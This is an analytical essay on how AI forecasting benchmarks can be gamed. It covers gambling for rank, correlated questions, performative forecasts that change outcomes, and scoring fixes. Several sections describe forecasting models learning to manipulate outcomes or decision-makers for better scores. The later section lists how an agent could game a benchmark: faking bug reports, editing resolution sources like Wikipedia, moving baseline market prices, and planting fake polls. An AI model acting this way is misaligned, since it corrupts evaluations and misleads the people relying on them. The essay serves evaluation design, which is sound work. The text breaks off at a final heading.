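Suppose a benchmark asks 100 yes-or-no questions whose answers all depend on the same election, and each of the two candidates has a 50% chance of winning. An honest forecaster answers 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. Another forecaster assumes one candidate will win and answers 0% or 100% throughout. She scores a perfect 0 if right and 1, the worst possible score, if wrong. Her expected score is 0.5, twice the honest forecaster's, but she still beats him half the time.

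If ten entrants each pick a side at random, the chance that at least one scores 0 is $1-(1/2)^{10}$, or 99.9%. So the honest forecaster comes first in about one in a thousand contests, even though they have the best expected score.

Adding questions doesn't help an honest forecaster finish first if the questions all depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin toss that sets the chance of Yes on every question to either two thirds or one third. An honest forecaster, who doesn't know how the coin landed, answers 50% on each question. His expected logarithmic score is −0.69 per question, where higher is better. The expected score is −0.64 for a forecaster who bets on the right side of the coin and −0.87 for one who bets on the wrong side. As the number of questions grows, the honest forecaster becomes more likely to finish between the two.

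Even in a contest with a single question, a forecaster can have a better chance of winning if she exaggerates. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) describe two forecasters who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance, respectively. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best choice in every case unless it picks the winner partly at random.

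Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest with five unrelated numerical questions to measure how much a forecaster could gain by distorting forecasts. A perfect forecaster who knew the true probability distribution of every answer competed against 30 less accurate players. With honest forecasts, the perfect forecaster reached the top three 13.46% of the time, compared with 9.7% if the top three were drawn at random. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These were the best results from many distortions, so the true gains are probably a little smaller. The benefit of distorting one forecast shrank considerably once a contest had about ten questions.

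In a simulation with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful group was skilled forecasters who took the question closest to 50% and randomly answered 0% or 100%. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached the top five less often than any other group, including the unskilled.

*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) finds that when a contest has many forecasters relative to the number of events, they bet on particular outcomes and the winner is whoever happened to pick the right one. The winner's forecasts then reveal little, and an outsider can estimate the probabilities only from how many entrants bet on each outcome.

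### People who have done it

Scott Alexander ran a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 questions about 2022. In *Who Predicted 2022* (2023), the winner, Ryan Kupyn, says he tried to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. He thought that other entrants underestimated the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He therefore gave all these outcomes higher probabilities than he would have given each alone, because "last place was no worse than second". He thinks he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

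Kupyn does forecasting research at Amazon, and Alexander credits him with skill as well as luck. The eighth-place entrant had also played to win and said so when he entered, although honest predictions were the best strategy according to the entry form.

Andrew Landgraf used software to do something similar in a 2017 contest on college basketball. Witkowski and colleagues quote his account of building one model of the games and another of his rivals' likely submissions, then searching for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

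A contestant's incentives can also change during a contest. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes a football forecasting tournament that the paper's author was leading with a few games to go. He then switched to much more cautious forecasts than his own calculations gave. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which a rival had been submitting all along. Players who are slightly behind have the opposite incentive and may gamble to catch up. The paper proposes collecting every forecast before the first game, but a tournament that releases new questions every week can't do that.

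### Whether AI agents do it

No published study appears to have shown an AI agent gambling for rank in this way. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current systems do this. They also note that models often give inconsistent answers to related questions, whereas a bet like Kupyn's requires making the same assumption in every answer. According to Metaculus, most winning bots average several forecasts, adjust them for calibration and cap extreme probabilities, which makes all-in bets harder.

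A leaderboard can reward such bets even when nobody makes them on purpose. Suppose 100 models have different biases and one of them overrates incumbents in every election. In a good year for incumbents, that model may come first, and its developer may believe that it is the best forecaster.

### Many entries and the winner's curse

The top entry's score tends to overstate its skill, because luck helped it reach the top. This is called the winner's curse. If 100 equally skilled entries each have a standard error of 0.01 in their Brier scores, and their luck is independent, the best will look about 0.025 better than it is. With ten entries, it will look about 0.015 better. Metaculus compares this to tossing 100 fair coins five times each. About three will land heads every time, and someone who saw only those three might conclude they were biased. Dominus therefore corrected for the number of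 tests when he compared 527 entries with the market.

One team can create this advantage for itself by entering several times. In the election contest, it can guarantee a perfect score with two entries, one for each candidate. If the questions depended on five separate elections, it would need 32 entries. Sempere and Lawsen point out that fake accounts can also help on platforms that score forecasters relative to one another, because bad forecasts from the fake accounts make the real one look better.

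### What 100 related questions are worth

The 100 election questions contain only one piece of information about skill. Most sets of questions are less closely related, and a standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

A comparison of two forecasters uses the difference between their scores on each question. If the average correlation between these differences is only 0.1, 100 questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Adding more questions with the same correlation could never raise that effective number above ten.

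Evaluators rarely know the correlation, so Metaculus proposed a rule of thumb in 2024. One of its question groups asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. If the virus spread, many of the answers would be Yes, and if it didn't, most would be No. For a group of $N$ logically related questions, Metaculus gives each a weight of

$$\frac{\log_2(N+1)}{N+1}.$$

Three related questions then count as 1.5, and 64 count as about six.

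These weights changed the rankings considerably when Metaculus applied them partway through its first bot tournament. One of its own bots rose from 13th to 6th because three questions about geomagnetic storms, on which it had done badly, together now counted as only 1.5 questions. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus concedes that the weights are partly a matter of judgment, but moves this large show that the unweighted ranks meant little.

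### Questions that end early

A leaderboard can also favour forecasters who say Yes too often. Metaculus imagines 100 questions about whether something will happen within ten years, each with a 20% chance. After one year, about two have resolved, both Yes. A forecaster who said 50% on every question has a Brier score of 0.25 on those two, while one who correctly said 20% has a worse score of 0.64. The accurate forecaster may have to wait years to overtake the other. Metaculus avoided this in its analysis by leaving out questions that resolved before their scheduled date.

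Sempere and Lawsen found a related flaw in the scoring rule that Good Judgment Open used in 2021. The rule averaged a forecaster's Brier scores over the time a question was open, but a question that closed early counted as much as one that ran its full course. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, which would close the question, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. The first two weeks determine the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for those two weeks.

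The fix is to give questions that end early proportionally less weight, as Metaculus already did. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew of the flaw and that the platform its superforecasters use has a proper rule.

### Rare events in an average score

Even without gambling or luck, an average Brier score depends mostly on questions with uncertain answers. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate expects a score of 0.25 on a question with even odds but only 0.0475 on one with a 5% chance, so better forecasting can improve the score much less on the rare event.

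Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on 50 questions about rare events and 50 even-odds questions, using a score where lower is better. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but gives the base rate on the even-odds questions, for an average of 0.125. The other gives the base rate on the rare events but improves to 0.15 on the even-odds questions, for an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster ranks higher, although someone who worries about rare disasters would much rather have the first.

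ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment doesn't change this, because it subtracts the same amount from both forecasters on each question. The logarithmic score helps a little, because it makes perfect knowledge of a 5% event worth about 29% as much as perfect knowledge of an even-odds event, compared with 19% under the Brier score. Evaluators who care about rare events need to report scores on them separately, with enough questions for some of the events to happen.

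### Wrong resolutions

The official answer to a forecasting question is sometimes wrong. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 questions that AI agents had resolved. The agents had answered two incorrectly and had answered two others that they should have annulled. These four cases give an estimated error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Platforms run by people have problems too, and Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions.

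Wrong resolutions do the most harm to forecasters who are confident and right. A 98% forecast for an event that happened should score 0.0004, but it scores 0.96 if the official answer is No. Three questions in Alexander's contest had flawed resolutions, including one on whether a cabinet-level official would resign. Correcting them changed who finished third, fourth and fifth, and moved a few very confident entrants by dozens of places.

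Forecasters who expect some answers to be recorded wrongly have a reason to avoid extreme probabilities, especially under the logarithmic score. Paleka and colleagues calculate the best limits for a simple case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a share $\eta$ of the answers is reversed. The lower limit is $2\eta/(1+2\eta)$, and the upper limit is one minus that value. If 2% of answers are reversed, forecasts should stay between 3.8% and 96.2%. Applying the limits improves the average score by less than 0.001, so they hardly matter unless a contest has many near-certain questions.

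### Remedies and their costs

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. A forecaster who picks a side at random in five elections has a 1 in 32 chance of being right every time. The forecast dates must change as well as the questions, because one election can affect events throughout the following year. Metaculus (2026) runs three main bot tournaments a year, so five separate periods would take well over a year, and developers would have changed their bots by then. It also runs two-week rounds of about 60 questions, but a single event can affect several rounds in a row, and Metaculus expects the automated resolutions in these rounds to be slightly noisier.

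Limiting entries takes fewer resources. The rules in Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allow each user one prize-eligible bot but don't limit entries. Two bots, Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, finished second and fifth that spring with almost identical average scores, which opposite bets wouldn't produce. A stricter limit would stop developers from comparing two systems on the same questions, and it wouldn't help against ten unrelated entrants who each pick a side.

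Organisers can remove the incentive to gamble by sharing the prize according to score, but the details matter. If they simply divide each forecaster's score by the total, honesty is no longer the best choice, because the total depends on the outcome. Witkowski and colleagues instead hold a lottery. With $n$ forecasters and scores $R_i$ between 0 and 1, where higher is better, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

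$$f_i=\frac{1}{n}\left(1+R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\right).$$

A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. But nobody's chance can exceed $2/n$, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants wins at most 2% of the time. A second version holds a lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, it almost always picks the best forecaster. It also guarantees honest forecasts only when the questions are independent, so the guarantee doesn't cover the election contest.

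Metaculus rejected prizes proportional to total score because everyone would have received very little. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* explains that Metaculus instead based prizes on the square of the total, which would have given the best forecaster 21% of the prize money on average in past tournaments. Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores* correctly advises forecasters to report their honest beliefs to maximise their total score, but squaring that total rewards risk. A certain total of 10 has a square of 100, while an even chance of 0 or 20 has an average square of 200. This gives forecasters an incentive to gamble, though a weaker one than when the winner takes everything.

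Evaluators can account for correlation by treating all the questions that depend on one election as a single group, which widens the confidence intervals. If 100 questions count as only 50 independent ones, the interval grows by about 41%, and evaluators need twice as many questions to restore its original width. They also have to decide which questions belong together. If the whole test depends on one election, there is only one group, and no calculation can show how much the scores would vary in another year.

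Paleka and colleagues also recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration. Even proper rules can rank forecasts differently. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 51% has a slightly better expected Brier score than one of 90%, but the 90% forecast does better on the spherical score, another proper rule. When several measures are reported, a developer can advertise whichever one ranks its system highest, so organisers should name the main measure before the results are in. Reporting more measures also doesn't help identify a lucky gamble, because the forecaster who picked the right candidate in the election contest has a perfect result on all of them.

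## When announcing a forecast changes the outcome

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. That assumption fails if people act on the forecast. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast that a bank is likely to suffer a run. Some depositors then withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave this effect its name in machine learning, where a prediction is called performative if announcing it changes the probability of the event it is about.

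A performative forecast changes an event's probability by influencing the people who read it, whether or not the forecaster intends any effect. An ordinary forecasting error leaves that probability unchanged, however large the error is. Performative forecasting also differs from deliberate action, such as trading or posting to bring about an event, because an agent that does these things is doing more than forecasting.

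### Forecasts that stay true once published

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked when a public prediction can still come true even though people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey with the same main title as the 2020 paper, restates their answer. Let $R(r)$ be the event's probability after the forecaster announces $r$. The forecast is a fixed point if $R(r)=r$, meaning the forecaster still believes it after accounting for its effect. If $R$ is continuous, a fixed point always exists, because $R(0)$ can't be below 0 and $R(1)$ can't be above 1, so the curve must meet the line $R(r)=r$ somewhere.

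There may be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank whose probability of a run depends on the published forecast as follows:

$$R(r)=r-\tfrac{3}{2}(r-0.1)(r-0.6)(r-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each remain accurate once published, so all three are honest by this standard. However, the newspaper's choice of which one to print matters a great deal to the bank's customers.

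If readers act only when the forecast crosses a threshold, $R$ jumps and there may be no fixed point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such thresholds are common in practice. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always works. Every forecast is then wrong, because a forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak and any other forecast is followed by one.

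Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a learning algorithm can always be calibrated over many forecasts, however people react to them, if it chooses the forecasts partly at random. In the outbreak example, the algorithm could switch at random between 49% and 51%, and outbreaks would follow about half of its forecasts.

Perdomo also shows that calibration guarantees little when forecasts affect outcomes. If an event's probability always became whatever the forecaster announced, the forecaster would be perfectly calibrated whether it announced 50% every time or 100% every time. Its Brier score would be 0.25 in the first case and a perfect zero in the second. A calibration check therefore can't show whether a forecaster is predicting events or causing them.

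### Why proper scoring rewards a false report

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses a model in which the probability drifts toward the forecast. If the event would have probability $p$ without a forecast, announcing $r$ changes it to

$$\alpha r+(1-\alpha)p,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no influence) to 1 (complete influence). Take $p=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Announcing 0.6 leaves the probability where it was, so 0.6 is the fixed point, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. Announcing certainty raises the probability to 0.8. The forecast is now wrong by 20 percentage points, but its expected score is 0.20, which is better.

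If $q$ is the probability after the announcement, the expected score is still $(r-q)^2+q(1-q)$, but the forecaster can now also change $q(1-q)$, which shrinks as the event becomes more certain. Because the error is squared, a slight exaggeration adds almost nothing to it, but reduces $q(1-q)$ in proportion to the size of the exaggeration. Chan proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has this flaw in the drift model, except when $p$ is exactly 0, 0.5 or 1.

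A forecaster's gain depends heavily on her influence on the outcome. The table applies Chan's formula for the best report under the Brier score to an event with $p=0.6$.

| Influence ($\alpha$) | Best report | Probability after it | Gain over honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60.6% | 60.0% | 0.00003 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 61.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.40 | 80% | 68% | 0.008 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 80% | 0.040 |

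A forecaster has almost no reason to exaggerate when its forecast barely affects the outcome, but with strong influence it can score better by making a bad outcome more likely. In the bank example, an honest forecast of a 10% chance of a run has an expected Brier score of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain raises its probability to 94.6% and lowers the expected score to 0.054, the best available.

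### Whether another scoring rule would help

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem. For each rule, they could construct a case with exactly one fixed point in which some other report scores better. If the forecast's influence on the outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, apart from reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. Under the Brier score, the best report on a yes-or-no question can differ from the resulting probability by up to half of $\alpha$, or 10 percentage points if $\alpha$ is 0.2.

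If there are two possible outcomes and evaluators know a limit on the forecast's influence, they can choose a scoring rule whose best reports are as close as they like to what the forecaster believes after the announcement. If the probability always moves less than the forecast does, the best reports are also close to the single fixed point. The rule uses an exponential function to keep the penalty for misreporting large compared with the benefit of shifting the outcome.

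This rule penalises misreports very unevenly. Suppose $\alpha$ can be as high as 0.5 and evaluators want reports accurate to about 0.7 percentage points. The rule must then penalise a small misreport near 67% about 360 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%. A model trained with this rule might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. The rule also always favours the highest or the lowest fixed point, so in the bank example the forecaster would still prefer a forecast near 10% or 90% for reasons unrelated to honesty.

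When a question has three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the reports with the highest expected score are arbitrarily close to honest. Even when a forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome, the worst-case error grows at least in proportion to that influence. This matters for tournaments because FutureEval also includes numerical and multiple-choice questions.

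To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated questions with five possible outcomes, scored with the Brier rule, and chose at random how the forecast influenced the outcome. Across 948 completed runs, the best report was on average 0.100 from the true probabilities, about the same as wrongly moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Its average distance from the fixed point was 0.152. Few real forecasts influence events as strongly as these simulated ones did. The trend line fitted to the errors implies a mean strength of about 0.56, where 0 is no influence.

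### What training would teach an agent

An agent trained on past events may never learn to manipulate outcomes through its forecasts, because the forecasts can't change those events and manipulation therefore earns no reward. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that such training doesn't reward an agent for ignoring its own influence either. The training therefore doesn't determine what the agent will do once it knows that people read its forecasts.

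*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways the behaviour could arise, including selection. A developer who runs many versions of an agent in public and keeps the best scorers may unintentionally be keeping those whose forecasts influenced events. An agent that searches possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score could also find the same strategy by itself.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that avoid the incentive. The developer treats the outcomes that followed the last forecast as given, fits the next forecast to them, publishes it and repeats. Under suitable conditions the forecasts settle at a fixed point, where the forecast equals the probability that results from publishing it. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% leads to a probability of 47.6%, and repetition brings the forecast down to 10%. A first forecast of 70% ends up at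 90%. The forecasts become honest, but whether the bank is likely to survive depends on the first forecast.

### Audits

Chan proposes checking forecasters and fining them for misreporting, with a larger expected fine the further the report is from $p$. Adding fines to a proper scoring rule reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. Chan therefore also replaces the reward for accuracy with a fixed payment, so the forecaster can earn more only by reporting $p$ to avoid fines.

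That works in theory because the auditor's chance of catching a false report depends on how far the report is from $p$. But an auditor who knew $p$ would have little need for a forecaster. Chan concedes that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one, and that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm. A fixed payment also gives the forecaster no reason to do better research, and it would be useless in a benchmark, where the score is meant to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

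An audit can also reward the wrong target. In a second model by Chan, a confident forecast makes the event less certain, as when supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote. Suppose a candidate would have a 90% chance if nobody published a forecast. Announcing 90% lowers the chance to about 64%, while announcing about 78% would lower it to the number announced. An audit that rewards reporting $p$, the chance with no published forecast, would make the forecaster publish 90%, the less accurate number.

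### A forecast for each possible action

A forecaster can also give a separate forecast for each action the reader might take. In the outbreak example, she can predict a large outbreak without distancing and none with it, and both forecasts stay true whatever the government decides. Boeken and colleagues show that this guarantees a correct forecast if the forecast affects the outcome only through the reader's action and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. Separate forecasts of a bank run with and without central bank intervention would lack this guarantee, because depositors can also read them and react.

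Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may score better by giving a false one, because evaluators can only score the forecast for the action that the reader takes. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, a company can launch a product in France, with a 50% chance of success, or in Spain, with a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the company chooses France and her expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If she claims that the chance in France is only 20%, the company chooses Spain, where her correct forecast has an expected score of about 0.19, and her false claim about France is never tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how readers choose, ordinary scoring rules fail even with conditional forecasts.

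One of their solutions gives the forecaster a stake in the decision. Her score is the company's payoff plus an accuracy bonus too small to outweigh the difference between the options. If success is worth 1 and the bonus is 0.2 times one minus the Brier score, an honest forecast earns her 0.65 on average and the lie earns about 0.41. The method assumes that the company always follows the better forecast, that its payoff is known, and that the evaluator knows the smallest difference between options. Hudson objects that people often can't specify exactly what they want. The score would also rank forecasters poorly, because it would mostly measure how well the company did.

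Another solution is to remove the reward for predictability. If evaluators could subtract the $q(1-q)$ term from the expected Brier score, only the error would remain. In Chan's example, the honest report would score 0 and the false one 0.04. Evaluators don't know $q$, but Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate the error from at least two outcomes that followed the same forecast and the same action. This could work for traffic forecasts or for medical risk estimates given to many patients, but not for a single election. In the launch example, lying about France would neither improve nor worsen the forecaster's score.

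The company could instead choose an option at random and give the score extra weight when that option was unlikely to be chosen. Every forecast then has some chance of being tested. Hudson doubts that people could commit to this if some options are disastrous.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's own solution needs at least two forecasters, who each give a forecast for every option. Each forecaster's score is her own accuracy $s_i$ minus the average accuracy of the others:

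$$S_i=s_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s_j$$

The forecasters' scores add up to zero. A forecaster who steers the company toward a more predictable option gains nothing, because everyone's accuracy improves equally.

The rule also makes lies unstable. Suppose both forecasters say that France has a 20% chance. Their scores are equal, so each gets zero. If one of them switches to the true 50%, and the company goes by the most favourable forecast for each option, it chooses France. The honest forecaster then has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and her rival 0.34. Lower scores are better, so she gains by telling the truth. Hudson proves that, in equilibrium, the company picks its best option and gets honest forecasts for it. Among rules that treat all options and outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this. If the list of options is long, the company can repeatedly split it in half and ask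 which half to pursue, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If a rival knows nothing and always answers 50%, her Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens, so subtracting it does nothing to discourage manipulation. Hudson leaves the case of forecasters with different information to future work. The forecasters also mustn't collude, and the company has to follow its decision rule even when their forecasts conflict.

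Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on accuracy alone learned to steer a simulated decision-maker toward predictable actions. They became more accurate about the action the decision-maker chose but less accurate about the others, and the quality of its decisions stopped improving. With zero-sum training, the networks became more accurate about all the actions, and the decisions kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. The experiment shows that this training can work, but not how often the problem arises, because Hudson deliberately trained the networks on the effects of their own forecasts.

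Hudson acknowledges that the method doesn't cover forecasters that can influence the event by means other than their forecasts. Such a forecaster can make its own forecast come true at its rivals' expense, so the benefit of influencing the outcome no longer cancels out.

Scoring entrants relative to one another gives a tournament some of the same protection without conditional forecasts. Suppose all the rivals in Chan's drift model report $p$ and only one entrant's forecast affects the event. If that entrant reports $r$, its expected Brier score is worse than theirs by $(1-2\alpha)(r-p)^2$. Exaggerating therefore improves its expected relative score only if the forecast moves the probability more than halfway from $p$ to $r$.

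### Scoring only what nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring forecasts only when nobody reads them. They had in mind an AI system capable enough to manipulate people through its answers. A random draw occasionally hides a forecast from everyone, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. People read all the other forecasts, but those earn no score. The forecaster cannot raise its score by influencing readers, so it does best by reporting the probability the event would have if nobody read the forecast, which is 0.6 in Chan's example.

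The drawback is that the forecast may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company earned a fixed profit $u$. If people read it, the company earned $0.7u$ plus 0.6 times the forecast. The network learned to predict $u$ almost perfectly, but its error stayed high when people read the forecasts. For a company with a $u$ of 6, the network would forecast 6, and the company would earn 7.8 if people read that forecast. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after people read it.

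Which number is better depends on the reader's question. A health ministry deciding whether to act wants to know how many people will fall ill if it does nothing, which is close to what a forecast predicts if nobody reads it. An investor wants to know what a company will earn, including any effect of publishing the forecast.

The method also requires people to carry on as if the hidden forecast didn't exist. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody still has to test the treatment. People can't ask a second forecaster instead, because the first might then predict the effects of the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which forecasts go unread only inside the system's planning model. This avoids having to hide real forecasts, but the system must plan with that model as intended.

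Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about ignoring forecasts as a general solution, because other AI systems will be forecasting the same events. Hiding one copy's forecast achieves little if people read nearly identical forecasts from other copies of the same model. The method also requires many questions, since evaluators who hide 1% of forecasts need 10,000 questions to get 100 scores.

### How much this matters in benchmarks

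Current benchmarks don't guarantee that forecasts stay unread until the events happen. ForecastBench (Karger and colleagues) publishes forecasts a day after the deadline, often long before the events, and also releases the models' rationales. *Foresight Arena* keeps predictions sealed only until the deadline, to stop agents copying one another. In its 2024 bot tournament, Metaculus hid the bots' reasoning from competitors until each question closed.

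Benchmark forecasts are unlikely to change outcomes, mainly because hardly anyone acts on a single one. A central bank, for example, doesn't set interest rates based on a bot's comment. No one seems to have measured the influence of these forecasts, but Chan's model can be used to estimate how much it could affect scores. Even with $\alpha=0.05$, which would be remarkable for one bot among hundreds, exaggerating the forecast for an event with a 60% chance improves the expected Brier score by only 0.00003. To gain 0.005, about the size of Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions, an agent would need an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.15 on every question, even if every event had a 90% chance. Leaked answers and copied prices are much larger threats to current scores.

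Evaluators could measure how much announcing a forecast changes the outcome by publishing a random half of the forecasts and hiding the rest until the events are over. If publishing a forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely, the published forecasts should match outcomes more closely than the hidden ones. A test with a few hundred questions would detect only a strong effect, but a weak one would hardly change the rankings.

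The risk would grow if many people relied on the same forecaster, especially for events that depend on what people expect, such as bank runs and changes in share prices. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) warns that AI forecasts could become self-fulfilling by influencing decision-makers, markets and public opinion. Readers may bring about an outcome none of them wants. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model predicts that share prices will fall. Every investor would prefer them to rise, but each is still better off selling. Several agents built on the same model could together have this effect even if each had few readers.

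If a research funder used forecasts to choose experiments, only the chosen experiments would produce results to score. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) used language models to forecast 3,068 results from 39 papers, based on plans that researchers had registered in advance. The forecasts clearly beat simple benchmarks, and the paper suggests using such forecasts in policy and research decisions. Unless the funder also ran a few rejected experiments, a forecaster could improve its record by predicting that the experiments hardest to forecast would find nothing, so that the funder would not run them.

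## When an agent can act on the event it forecasts

A published forecast changes an event only if people react to it, but an agent that can post comments, edit pages, cast votes or place bets can change an event even if nobody reads its forecast. If the agent raises an event's probability to 90% and then forecasts 90%, its forecast is honest and correct, so a scoring rule that penalises false reports won't penalise it.

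### Four things an agent can change

The most direct target is the event itself. If the question is whether a small open-source software project will publish its next version by Friday, an agent with an ordinary account on the project's site could fix the last bugs to speed up the release, or file dozens of invented bug reports to delay it.

An agent could also change the source used to resolve a question, rather than the event itself. In mid-November 2025, a widely used map of the war in Ukraine briefly showed a Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad that had not happened. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the advance disappeared from the map after a Polymarket bet that relied on the map had resolved. The Institute for the Study of War, the think tank that runs the map, confirmed in its *Statement on ISW Mapping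 Methodology* (2025) that nobody had approved the edit, but did not mention betting. The edit presumably required access to the institute's systems, but ForecastBench takes some of its questions from Wikipedia, where changing an article usually requires only a browser.

On market questions, an agent could manipulate the baseline price, which for ForecastBench is the price on the day forecasts are due. An agent with a Manifold account could bet against its own view shortly before that day, making the price less accurate and its forecast look better by comparison. Moving an accurate price by five percentage points adds $0.05^2$, or 0.0025, to the price's expected Brier score. If the agent did this on every question, it would gain about half of Cassi's lead over the superforecasters. Other entries that answered the same questions would gain just as much, so the agent would overtake only entries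 that had answered different ones.

Finally, an agent could target the other people and bots forecasting the same event. In 2017 an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published an apparently fake poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* reports that the price of a Stabenow win on PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. Kid Rock shared the poll and later said he would take a hard look at running, so false information meant for forecasters may also have affected the event.

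In another case, in August 2026, a 21-year-old published invented polls under the name Median Strategies. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that several news organisations presented the figures as real, and that the mayor of Los Angeles shared a poll that showed her ahead. The man denied placing any bets, and people with knowledge of his Kalshi account said the company had found none on those races. Kalshi said its markets had barely reacted. A forecasting agent that relied on the news coverage could easily have done worse than those markets. To try to mislead its rivals in this way, an agent would need only a website and a social media account.

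### When predictability pays and when surprise pays

If an agent raises an event's probability from 50% to 90%, the expected Brier score of an honest forecast falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Lowering the probability to 10% has the same effect, so an agent trained only for accuracy has reason to choose whichever direction is easier. In the case of the software release, causing a delay is probably easier.

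Trading creates a different incentive because it rewards causing an unlikely event more than preventing it. A trader who buys a contract for 5 cents and then causes the event receives $1, a gain of 95 cents. If she buys the opposite contract for 95 cents and prevents the event, she gains only 5 cents. The table shows what an agent gains when it fully controls an event that the market correctly prices at 5%, and forecasts and bets on the result it brings about.

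| Reward | Agent prevents the event | Agent causes the event |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in its own expected Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Trading profit per contract | 5 cents | 95 cents |
| Lead over the market's Brier score | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Scoring agents by their improvement on the market price is a good way to expose copied forecasts, but it rewards an agent that can act far more for causing a surprise than for preventing one. Any ranking does the same. An agent trying only to get a low Brier score can make the world more predictable, but an agent trying to come first gains more by making one unlikely event happen. If its rivals each forecast 5% for that event, they get a Brier score of 0.9025 on the question. In a test with 100 questions, this would put an agent that forecast the event with near certainty about 0.009 ahead of them, nearly twice Cassi's lead over the superforecasters.

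Complete control isn't necessary. If a trader buys $n$ contracts at price $c$, raises the event's probability to $q$, and spends $K$ on doing so, her expected profit is

$$n(q-c)-K.$$

If she buys 10,000 contracts at 5 cents each and raises the probability to 50%, she expects to make $4,500 before the cost of the campaign, although in practice her own purchases would push up the price. A benchmark offers less money to gain. According to Metaculus, the whole prize pool for FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament was $58,000. But a developer may value the publicity from a high rank, and an agent trained on its score doesn't need a financial motive.

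### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

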